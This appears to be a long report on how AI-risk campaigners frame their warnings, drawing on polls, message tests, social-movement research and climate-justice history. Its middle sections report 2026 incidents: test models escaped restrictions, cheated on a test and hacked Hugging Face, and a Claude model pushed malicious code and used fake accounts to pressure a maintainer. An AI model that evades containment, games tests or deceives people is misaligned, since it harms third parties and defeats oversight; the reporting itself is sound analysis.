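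Different levels of worry don't seem to explain this gap. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms* cites polls in which three in four Americans worried about AI replacing jobs and seven in ten opposed a data centre in their area. Those figures are close to the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. But a nurse who worries about her job is much more likely than one who worries about human survival to have a colleague who asks her to do something about it.

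The main counterevidence is PauseAI, which addresses its warning to everybody and still drew tens of thousands of sign-ups in Britain and a bigger crowd than Kenilworth's neighbours or Pull The Plug's December march. So some people will turn out for humanity, probably those who already fear extinction. For most others, "humanity" looks more useful as the name of a coalition than as a reason to turn out, and they are more likely to come as parents, workers or neighbours.

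Protesting together can also give people a shared identity, which may be how a campaign about everyone's survival gets a "we" of its own. Just before the Kenilworth protesters started marching, heavy rain began to fall through wildfire smoke. Spaziani took the megaphone and pointed out Toni, a woman in a wheelchair who had brought her oxygen tank. Spaziani said that if Toni could be there, everyone could keep going, and hardly anybody left.

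## What do message tests show about AI extinction warnings?

PauseAI's growing crowds show that some people will turn out to prevent extinction, but they are a poor guide to how others respond to the warning. Two studies tested which AI harms, such as extinction or job losses, would move members of the public to act, and extinction came last in both. This is good evidence that the usual extinction message is a weak way to reach the average adult. It is much weaker evidence about injustice frames, because the studies compared different harms rather than different ways of presenting the same harm.

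### The best and worst of four messages

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

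Market researchers call this method best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. It stops people from calling everything important, which they tend to do when they rate messages one at a time. The survey showed messages 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 times, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest score subtracts the number of times people picked a message as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divides by the number of times it appeared. For example, a message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 700 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.2. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

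| Theme | Overall result | Who responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Also high, and consistent across its three messages | Women, and people aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Trump voters and the oldest participants |
| Inequality | Picked as worst more often than as best | People aged 25 to 34 |
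| Mental health | Low, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Extinction | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

According to the paper's summary, extinction did worst in every demographic group. But in the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups and did better among the youngest adults. The overall pattern is still clear, and Trippenbach and colleagues, who reported it, themselves think AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand protection from it.

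The scores only compare the messages with each other. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the 18 scores must average about zero, and some would fall below zero whether all the messages were persuasive or none were. Extinction's low score therefore means that people found it less compelling than jobs or children, but it doesn't show that the warning has no effect or puts people off.

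Three sentences are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. Different sentences about extinction might also have changed that theme's score, though they would have had to do much better for it to score well.

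Another weakness is that participants were predicting their own behaviour, which people aren't always good at. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test advertisements on more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements urged people to come to a local climate event, while others politely invited them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that the messages people said would motivate them were not the ones that worked. A similar trial for AI might produce a different ranking from the one in the table.

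### Why might extinction have done so badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations, which they take from research on other subjects. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these directly for AI.

One reason extinction warnings may not hold people's attention is that people avoid thinking about death. Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing worldview. Someone who hears "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book about AI, may pay attention for a moment and then push the idea away. Cathy Rogers, who has worked on protest research for the British group Social Change Lab, similarly describes AI and climate change as "too terrifying to contemplate" in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

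This explanation doesn't fit the results very well. People in focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots. A child's death is among the most painful reminders of mortality, yet the messages about children did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also suggest death on an enormous scale, ranked in the middle. Terror management theory has other problems too. Twenty-one laboratories failed to reproduce one of its classic results in a project called Many Labs 4. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no sign that fear backfires in their review of frightening messages.

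Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system doubles in ability every year. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat will think it is 11 times as capable after ten years, but ten doublings would make it more than 1,000 times as capable. That person may find it absurd that today's chatbots could lead to human extinction within a decade.

Underestimating growth might explain why some people don't believe the warning, but many do believe it. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 Americans in October 2025 found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Underestimating growth can't explain why someone who thinks extinction is likely still finds a message about jobs more compelling. Predictions of mass unemployment also assume that AI will improve quickly,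 so the same mistake should weaken the message about jobs.

The last explanation is that people have nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction, whereas parents can imagine a chatbot befriending their child and workers can imagine losing their jobs. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. The lack of a personal connection also makes extinction warnings weak on experiential commensurability.

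This explanation fits the results best, with some qualifications. People may remember a message without acting on it. The children's theme was also the second choice of people who have no children, so a harm doesn't have to be the listener's own. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, may be a counterexample because it affected public opinion even though the nuclear war it showed had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew the pictures from Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That seems a fair answer, and it suggests that a remote danger can become easier to imagine once people have seen something like it.

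Their other evidence comes from Google searches between 2021 and 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare, even after hundreds of experts signed a warning in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the news of Raine's death made searches for both "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" jump. His parents had also sued OpenAI, so the story gave people both a child they could picture and a company they could blame. The searches can't show which of the two made people interested in regulation. Gamson would have expected the company to matter at least as much as the child.

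### A randomised trial in Britain

Social Change Lab ran a test that comes closer to real campaigning. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, it said there was virtually no research on how to mobilise people around AI. It planned to measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

The results came out in March 2026. Researchers gave 3,467 British adults information about AI harms, eleven in all, and measured how willing they were to act after reading it. They used random assignment and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search through the data afterwards for a flattering result. Four of the scores on the resulting index were:

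| Harm | Mobilisation index |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Of the eleven harms, environmental damage scored highest on the index of willingness to act, and extinction scored lowest. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act, and environmental damage would not necessarily bring out seven times as many protesters as extinction.

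More than a quarter of the participants (at least 867 people) signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is stronger evidence than a promise to act, although it takes a few seconds and the participants were already at a screen. The total doesn't show how many signatures each harm produced. Some people would presumably have signed without reading any message, since most Britons already want AI regulated.

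Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, while fear, anxiety and a fatalistic belief that nothing could change did not. People were also more willing to act when the harm seemed to be happening now and when they were concerned for others, especially people they felt responsible for.

This is the most direct support so far for applying Gamson's account of indignation to AI. But the researchers assigned what people read, not how angry they became, and people already inclined to protest may get angry more easily. To show that anger causes action, a trial would have to make some readers angrier than others about the same harm.

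The trial also distinguished concern from willingness to act. Reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. A war involving autonomous weapons is easy to imagine, and it may supply some of the steps to extinction that a bare warning leaves out. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported a related Social Change Lab finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Campaigners who want people to worry about extinction might therefore do better to start with weapons, though it is less clear that this would persuade anyone to join a march.

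### Why did jobs lead in only one study?

Jobs came first in the American survey but scored only 58 in the British trial, partly because the two studies tested different themes. Environmental damage, which scored highest in the British trial, was not in the American survey. The British trial covered relationships but not the specific danger of chatbots befriending children, which did nearly as well as jobs in the American survey. Neither study can show which theme would do best if people were offered all of them.

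The methods differed too. In the American survey, people glanced at four sentences and chose between them, which favours a subject already on their minds. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and the cost of living made jobs feel urgent. In Britain, people spent time reading before they answered. Job loss was the harm they mentioned most often without prompting, but not the harm that made them most willing to act.

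The American focus groups suggest a reason. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who thinks this way will worry about AI but may take an online course instead of joining a protest. In Gamson's terms, they blame nobody and don't see a "we" that could act.

Yet King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* reports that 65% of the British public expect the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. A campaign could use that belief to turn private worry into a grievance against a specific target.

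People can apparently come to agree with a campaign while becoming less willing to help it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most were pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, and many wanted the government to intervene. The researchers then showed some of them competing political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation. These arguments shifted people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action, including signing petitions on Change.org.

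That experiment did not mention extinction, and arguments that sounded like party politics may have put people off for that reason alone. Still, it suggests that job losses may not draw people into protest just because they rank first in a poll.

An online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, gives some independent support to the British result for the environment. Negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidising the technology. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. But the experiment measured opinions, so it can't confirm that environmental damage is the best subject for getting people to act.

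### Is the public losing its fear of AI?

Some people who want campaigners to stop leading with extinction also say that public fear is fading. They say concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, along with a 2023 British government survey, as evidence that concern held steady at around 60%.

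The two descriptions can't both be right if they refer to the same question. The 36% may come from a differently worded question, or may count only people with stronger concern. Evidence of a real fall would need to come from similar people answering the same question two years apart. Without it, the claim that concern has nearly halved is not reliable enough to use.

Other polls make it hard to believe that fear of AI has collapsed, though they used different questions and so can't show a trend. In the Yahoo News survey, 63% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. By September 2026, 63% feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac's 73% came from the same month.

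Campaigners can infer little about people's priorities from their concern about AI. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can also fear AI and still find it useful. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

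### The few people who do respond

Message tests measure how the average adult responds, but campaigns grow by recruiting a few unusual people. If 50,000 people signed up during PauseAI UK's surge in September 2026, they were about one in 1,100 British adults, and the British trial's sample of 3,467 would include roughly three of them. The trial's results could be accurate for the public as a whole without showing how messages affect the people who matter most to a small protest group.

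An extinction message can attract a fair number of people: the Care2 petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* had 29,455 signatures by late October 2026. But the petition combines extinction with an injustice. Its headline includes the complaint that Congress "Hasn't Passed a Single Law", and its text includes an objection to the AI industry writing its own rules. The signature total doesn't show which of the two persuaded people to sign, and there was no version about jobs or children to compare it with.

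PauseAI's London protest in February 2026 drew around 300 people, about five times as many as its mock trial the previous June and roughly a third as many as its protest that November. But PauseAI organised the February protest with Pull The Plug, and many people came for reasons other than extinction, so this growth is weak evidence that the extinction message works better than surveys suggest. Transformer's reporter met a group of picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that said "AI is the thief of everything". Others talked about data centres and their use of water. One man said his main worry was extinction, although he doubted that current models could cause it.

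Both message tests, from October 2025 and March 2026, came before the hacking incidents and insider warnings of September 2026. Campaigners should be careful about treating the rankings as permanent or assuming they have reversed, since nobody seems to have repeated either test since September.

Trippenbach and colleagues also identified an audience that may be more receptive. They grouped respondents to the five-country survey by attitude and called one group "World Guardians". These people tend to be richer, slightly older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions more than most. They were almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI would make life harder for future generations, even though they felt fairly safe in their own jobs. The group would include about 31 million adults across the five countries. The message test did not report their results separately,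 so it is only a guess that they would respond to extinction warnings.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a 2023 experiment in which vivid stories made people more concerned about the risks of AI. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to match in length and tone so that style wouldn't distort the result. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi likewise found, in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe. Extinction messages can therefore change what people think, but neither result shows that they change what people do. In the American message test, vivid storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk.

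### A different harm or a different wrong?

Campaigners who switch to data centres because extinction came last would be changing the harm, and might also be changing the frame without noticing. A data centre has an owner, a planning application and neighbours who never asked for it, while the usual extinction warning has no wrongdoer. Extinction may therefore have done badly because it is remote, because nobody seemed to be doing anything wrong, or both. These studies can't separate the explanations because they varied the harm without testing whether presenting the same harm as an injustice makes it more mobilising.

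The closest work concerns bias in AI systems. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Some participants read a short message about AI and bias, while others read nothing. Both groups then answered questions about AI, policies to prevent harm and how much people can achieve together. In separate discussions with 36 people, the researchers tried out appeals to justice, fairness, civil rights and human rights.

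Even this isn't quite a test of an injustice frame, because the appeal to justice included no accusation against anyone in particular. The message was that some communities had suffered historical injustices and that this must not continue. One of the metaphors the researchers tried in interviews came closer. It compared AI to a rigged game, whose rules reveal its designer's favouritism. A rigged game has a cheat and people who have been cheated, which is roughly what Gamson was looking for.

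A trial of extinction warnings could give two groups the same warning and petition, but tell only one group that companies are knowingly risking other people's lives. As with the consent argument, nobody appears to have published such a trial.

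## Can incidents and near misses stand in for victims?

Campaigners cannot show the public a victim of extinction by AI, but since July 2026 they have been able to point to AI systems that attacked real companies and people without orders. These incidents killed and injured nobody. They were near misses, which do little or no damage but show how serious damage could happen. The history of nuclear power suggests that a near miss can make a distant danger believable and even help to draw large protests. It is less clear that one can make people feel wronged, which probably depends on whether they can identify somebody who behaved badly.

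### Two ideas about sudden events

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and radioactive gases escaped. According to Missouri Western State University's *Walter Cronkite* (2016), the health effects were not serious, though activists and many residents disputed official assurances about the radiation. More than 100,000 people fled their homes. The largest of the demonstrations that followed, in New York, drew over 200,000 people.

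The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the communities around the plant. Many of his colleagues thought grievances explained little about protest, because there is always enough discontent to support it. They thought protest depends on whether people have money, organisers and friends who are already involved. Walsh thought the accident showed that grievances could matter a great deal. He used the term "suddenly imposed grievance" for one that an event forces on a community all at once.

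Walsh didn't think an accident was enough by itself. He argued that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available". *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985) quotes this line in discussing radioactive waste. It also suggests that people organise against technological hazards partly because they believe scientists understand the hazards and could control them, which may be harder to believe about AI.

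James Jasper, another sociologist, was more interested in people who join a movement without knowing anyone in it. He argued that an event or a piece of information can outrage them enough to make them inclined to act, which he called a "moral shock". When he and Jane Poulsen surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters, fewer of the animal rights protesters said that family, friends or earlier activism had brought them in. Shocks may therefore matter most to movements that have to recruit strangers.

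A family that left the area around Three Mile Island had a suddenly imposed grievance, while a viewer in Oregon who saw the family on the news might have had a moral shock. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared activists from four local groups that formed after the accident and found two separate paths into protest even near the plant.

The AI incidents of 2026 imposed almost nothing on ordinary people, so they can hardly count as grievances in Walsh's sense. At most, the incidents could work as moral shocks, and the evidence for those is mixed. Wrenn (2013) reviewed the research in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy* and concluded that the effect of moral shocks depends on context. Jasper and Poulsen also thought the most effective shocks came with a powerful symbol. Television could show the cooling towers at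 Three Mile Island every night, but there is nothing to film when an AI system breaks into a server.

### Why did this accident frighten people?

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay from a Stanford research fellowship on existential risks, reports that about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear power plants before the Three Mile Island accident and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% were on each side. Several nuclear accidents in earlier decades had attracted much less attention, although some of them had killed people and Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths. The number of casualties evidently didn't determine how strongly the public reacted.

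The essay gives several other reasons. Less than two weeks before the accident, cinemas began showing *The China Syndrome*, a film in which a power company covers up a near-meltdown. Reporters kept comparing the accident with the film. The accident took up 40% of evening news coverage in the first week. The film had already given people a story about how a reactor could fail, and the accident gave that story empirical credibility (the appearance of fitting real events).

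The company's behaviour also mattered. A spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", and soon afterwards the regulator said that one was possible. That unfounded reassurance seems to fit Gamson's idea of injustice better than the mechanical failure does.

Public alarm didn't necessarily make reactors safer. The Stanford essay describes the regulator's reforms after the accident as largely ineffective. It also attributes much or all of the later slowdown in reactor construction to economic trends and earlier regulation, whereas Missouri Western State University credits the near-catastrophe with helping environmentalists win the battle over nuclear energy. The essay rests on a single case and about 50 hours of work, so it is weaker evidence that the next near miss will change public opinion than that such a change is possible.

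### What OpenAI's models did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had relaxed the restrictions that normally limit such behaviour and tried to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They shared what they found with one another and obtained a limited amount of private data.

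Most of them already had the answer they needed because they had cheated. They carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test, so the break-in didn't improve any scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the incident led to new calls for curbs on AI.

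OpenAI's own conduct is more useful for an injustice frame than the hacking, because campaigners can point to a lapse and a missed warning by the company. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. It says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams had also noticed agents getting online without permission in late May.

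OpenAI published most of these embarrassing details itself. It called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The power company at Three Mile Island made people angrier by playing down the danger. OpenAI's openness may have made people less angry, but it also gave campaigners an admission to quote.

The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The incident did not necessarily cause this rise, because a great deal else happened in AI over the same period.

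### The Engagious focus groups

The most direct evidence on how the story affects an audience comes from Engagious, an American research firm. It ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. These were dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions.

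In the first round of dial tests, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Both conservatives and liberals then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Most of them hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

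The successful script followed this order:

1. Present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and the loss of privacy
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face incident as the example
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI itself becomes a threat
4. Specific rules, such as government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and an off-switch for emergencies

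Engagious had expected that starting with present problems would earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic ones, but it turned out to need a real incident in between. The incident may help by supplying one of the missing steps between a chatbot people use today and a system nobody can control.

The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which hadn't persuaded listeners who used AI, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may be why people in the second round began talking about *Terminator* and *2001*. There was no control group, and the published summary doesn't give the number of participants or the dial scores. It also doesn't report testing the same material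 in another order, so the sequence above worked but might not be the best one.

News is a less likely explanation. Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed incidents between the two rounds, but people who hadn't heard of Hugging Face probably hadn't heard of those incidents either.

OpenAI's announcement was major technology news, yet weeks later most people in these groups still hadn't heard about it. A near miss can persuade the public only if someone tells them about it.

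The story also wasn't needed to win support for rules. In the first round, people supported six different policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign that wants only those policies could leave catastrophe out. The incident may help a campaign for a complete halt, which needs people to believe in the larger danger, though Engagious didn't test whether anyone would march.

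### A real person as the target

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, found that models had taken unsanctioned actions during one of its own tests. It had set several models a hacking challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs.

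In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. When the project's maintainer objected, the model created fake people to apply pressure and wrote "I don't think your warning is fair", according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

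| | Hugging Face | The software project |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A company with a security team | A maintainer and other members of the public |
| Damage | Stolen passwords and some private data | None that AISI could find |
| Whose lapse was it? | OpenAI's, for testing without monitoring | Mainly AISI's, for allowing unmonitored internet access |
| What limited it? | Security staff at both companies | The maintainer's suspicion |

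The second case is closer to the mental template that Kurt Gray describes, because an agent deceives a person. Most people know what it is like when a stranger pressures them to do something they think is wrong. The model's excuse is also poor. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often told itself, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

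But blaming AISI is awkward for campaigners, because it is a public body that looks for dangers before models reach the public, which is roughly what many of them want governments to do. Anthropic shares the responsibility because it trained the model, but AISI ran the test. A campaigner who wants to make people angry at a company would do better with the Hugging Face case, even though its victim is less sympathetic.

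The maintainer also did not volunteer to be the face of a campaign. Campaigners can describe what happened without identifying the person, and naming a victim seems to add little.

### "The safeguards worked"

The same near miss can reassure people. At Three Mile Island, a prompt shutdown saved the plant. In Britain, the maintainer spotted the malicious code, and AISI's security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Someone who already trusts the industry could reasonably conclude that the system has several layers of protection and one of them worked.

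Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin have studied this problem with hurricanes and oil drilling. They found that people became more willing to take risks when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened. If the same is true of AI, campaigners need to explain how close an incident came to causing serious damage, and what would have happened if one person had made a different decision.

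They have some support from AISI, which wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The outcome depended on people being alert, and a more capable model might have fooled them. The Hugging Face incident is harder to present as a success, because the models got in. Still, OpenAI can say that the protections on its public products would have made such behaviour much rarer. In its tests after the incident, adding the normal ChatGPT set-up could reduce attempts to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold.

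Even the victims may not draw the conclusion that campaigners want. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. In a statement that OpenAI (2026) published, he said the incident proved that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", which is nearly the opposite of a pause.

### Too many alarms

The warnings also came close together. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed a different escape the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and AISI disclosed its own on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth Anthropic incident on 9 September. Cyber Daily headlined its report on the AISI case *Oh no, not again*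 (2026), and many readers probably felt the same way.

People may stop paying attention if every alarm ends with nobody hurt. Some evidence suggests that shocks can also wear down committed activists. Wrenn's *Shocked or Satiated?* describes a study in which violent images traumatised veteran animal rights activists more than they motivated them. However, reports of hacking are much less distressing than pictures of slaughter, and trauma among activists is a different problem from public boredom.

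Repetition can help too. Support for nuclear power seems to have recovered a few months after Three Mile Island, then fallen again, partly because a public report on the accident brought a second wave of coverage. PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups came in September 2026, after weeks of these stories, so the public had not tuned out by then. Another alarm may keep people's attention if it tells them something new, for example that a company ignored the last one.

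### Evidence of which danger?

An incident can be real and alarming without being evidence for the particular danger a campaign describes. OpenAI's models were cheating on a test, and Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task. Neither was trying to kill anyone or take control of a country. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's models got out of a closed test, some other companies had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. Martin thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. If so, the obvious remedy is to monitor tests properly, a much smaller step than halting AI development.

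Campaigners can answer that extinction warnings rest on several claims and that the incidents support some of them. It is now much easier to believe that AI systems will sometimes pursue a goal in ways their makers never intended, that they will deceive people and break rules to do it, and that their makers may not notice in time. But the incidents provide little evidence about whether a future system could overpower everyone who tried to stop it, the claim many doubters find hardest to accept.

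A prediction also counts for more than an explanation made afterwards. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to Scientific American. But that forecast was about cyberattacks by AI agents, so its success mainly supports further warnings about cyberattacks.

In one New York Times poll after Three Mile Island, 36% of people thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud. A movement might gain from such confusion for a while, but its opponents can easily correct it. They can do the same to an AI campaigner who says "a model escaped and tried to wipe us out." The campaigner could truthfully say "a model broke into another company while its makers weren't watching," and would still be faulting the makers for not watching.

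## How did the climate movement move from future generations to climate justice?

In the 1980s, climate campaigners had much the same problem that campaigners against AI catastrophe have now. Most of the harm lay in the future, many of its victims did not yet exist, and nobody in particular seemed to be doing anything wrong. Thirty years later, many campaigners described climate change as an injustice by rich countries and fossil-fuel companies against people already alive. Their demands had also changed, but the older appeal on behalf of future generations never disappeared.

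This change relied on the fact that the same greenhouse gases that harm people today will also harm their descendants. AI campaigners who want to make a similar change may have no equivalent fact to rely on.

### A danger to "mankind"

Malta brought climate change to the United Nations in 1988. According to Climate Home News, its foreign minister told the General Assembly that every human being had a fundamental right to a climate that best sustains life. That December, in *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), the Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind". The Assembly attributed it to "certain human activities" without saying whose. It mostly asked for research and international cooperation, and wanted industry to play its "due role".

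Malta had therefore claimed a right without accusing anyone of violating it, so the resolution gave people a reason to worry, and perhaps a duty to their descendants, but no one to be angry with.

The Climate Action Network, which environmental groups founded in 1989, decided to base all its political demands on peer-reviewed research, as Svensson and Wahlström (2021) recount in *Climate change or what?*. Opponents were disputing whether warming was real, so campaigners had to protect their credibility. But campaigners could not use science to settle what rich countries owed poor ones. They began to disagree about this during the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, as well as about carbon markets and disruptive protest.

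### Victims who could speak for themselves

The most complete early version of the justice frame is CorpWatch's *Bali Principles of Climate Justice* (2002). A coalition drafted the 27 principles in Bali that June and released them in August, at the time of the Earth Summit in Johannesburg. The 13 groups that endorsed them included Greenpeace International, India's National Fishworkers Forum and the Indigenous Environmental Network. They wanted to put "a human face" on climate change, and they modeled the principles on ones that American campaigners against environmental racism had adopted in 1991.

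| | UN General Assembly, 1988 | Bali Principles, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Mankind, in present and future generations | Mainly small island states, indigenous peoples, fishing communities, women, the young, the old and the poor |
| Culprits | "Certain human activities" | Industrialised nations and transnational corporations |
| Demands | Research, cooperation and timely action | Strict liability for fossil-fuel companies, full compensation for victims and no new fossil-fuel exploration |

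The coalition kept the unborn, but put them in the last of the 27 principles.

As the movement took up the cause of new victims, it also took on new demands. The coalition also wanted to stop the construction of nuclear power plants and large dams, although both produce electricity with low emissions. This could look self-defeating to someone concerned only with carbon dioxide, but people who would lose their village to a dam had an obvious reason to oppose building it.

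Some of the accusations went too far. The preamble claims that climate change violates the United Nations convention on genocide, which requires an intention to destroy a group. Oil companies have been greedy and careless, but there is no sign that they intended to destroy any group. On Gamson's account, an injustice frame requires less intent than that.

Five years later, activists at the UN talks in Bali formed a network called Climate Justice Now! Its founding statement (Climate Justice Now!, 2007) attacked carbon offsetting and carbon trading for forests as "false solutions". It also demanded huge payments from rich countries to poor ones in recognition of an "ecological debt", the idea that industrialised countries used far more than their share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases and owe the rest of the world for it. Calling the payments a debt rather than aid makes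 a rich country that refuses to pay look dishonest.

### Copenhagen splits the movement

According to *Seeking entry* (Allan, 2018), groups working on gender, labour, development and indigenous rights joined the UN climate talks in the mid-2000s and fragmented the campaigners there. *The fracturing of the climate network* (Busby, 2015), a review of a book by the political scientist Jennifer Hadden, describes the two rival networks that existed by the Copenhagen summit of December 2009. The Climate Action Network lobbied delegates and warned of a planetary emergency. Climate Justice Now! talked about poor countries, indigenous groups and women, and some of its members had tried to shut down trade summits. Few organisations belonged to both networks. Friends of the Earth had ties to each but wouldn't or couldn't mediate between them.

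Hadden found that groups allied in 2008 with organisations that used confrontational protest were more likely to use it themselves in 2009, even after she allowed for other explanations, such as seeing protests in the news.

The two networks held rival actions in Copenhagen. After the justice groups' direct action, the summit's organisers severely restricted campaigners' access for the last days of the talks. Busby describes the justice network's gains as "pretty slim pickings". A handful of governments, such as Bolivia's and Venezuela's, adopted its language, and moderate campaigners later did too. The financial crisis and a new American administration had made a treaty unlikely months before, so Busby doesn't blame the split for the failure to agree one.

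Most people on the streets hadn't adopted the new frame. Wahlström, Wennerhag and Rootes (2013), in *Framing "The Climate Issue"*, surveyed demonstrators in Copenhagen, Brussels and London around the time of the summit. A large proportion felt an affinity with the global justice movement, which campaigned against free-trade rules and the power of corporations. But when they said what should be done about the climate, there was little evidence of a climate justice frame. Some wanted to change the whole system and others wanted individuals to change their habits. (The survey analysis concerned solutions, so a protester who thought of climate change as an injustice but wanted a carbon tax might not show up as a supporter of the justice frame.)

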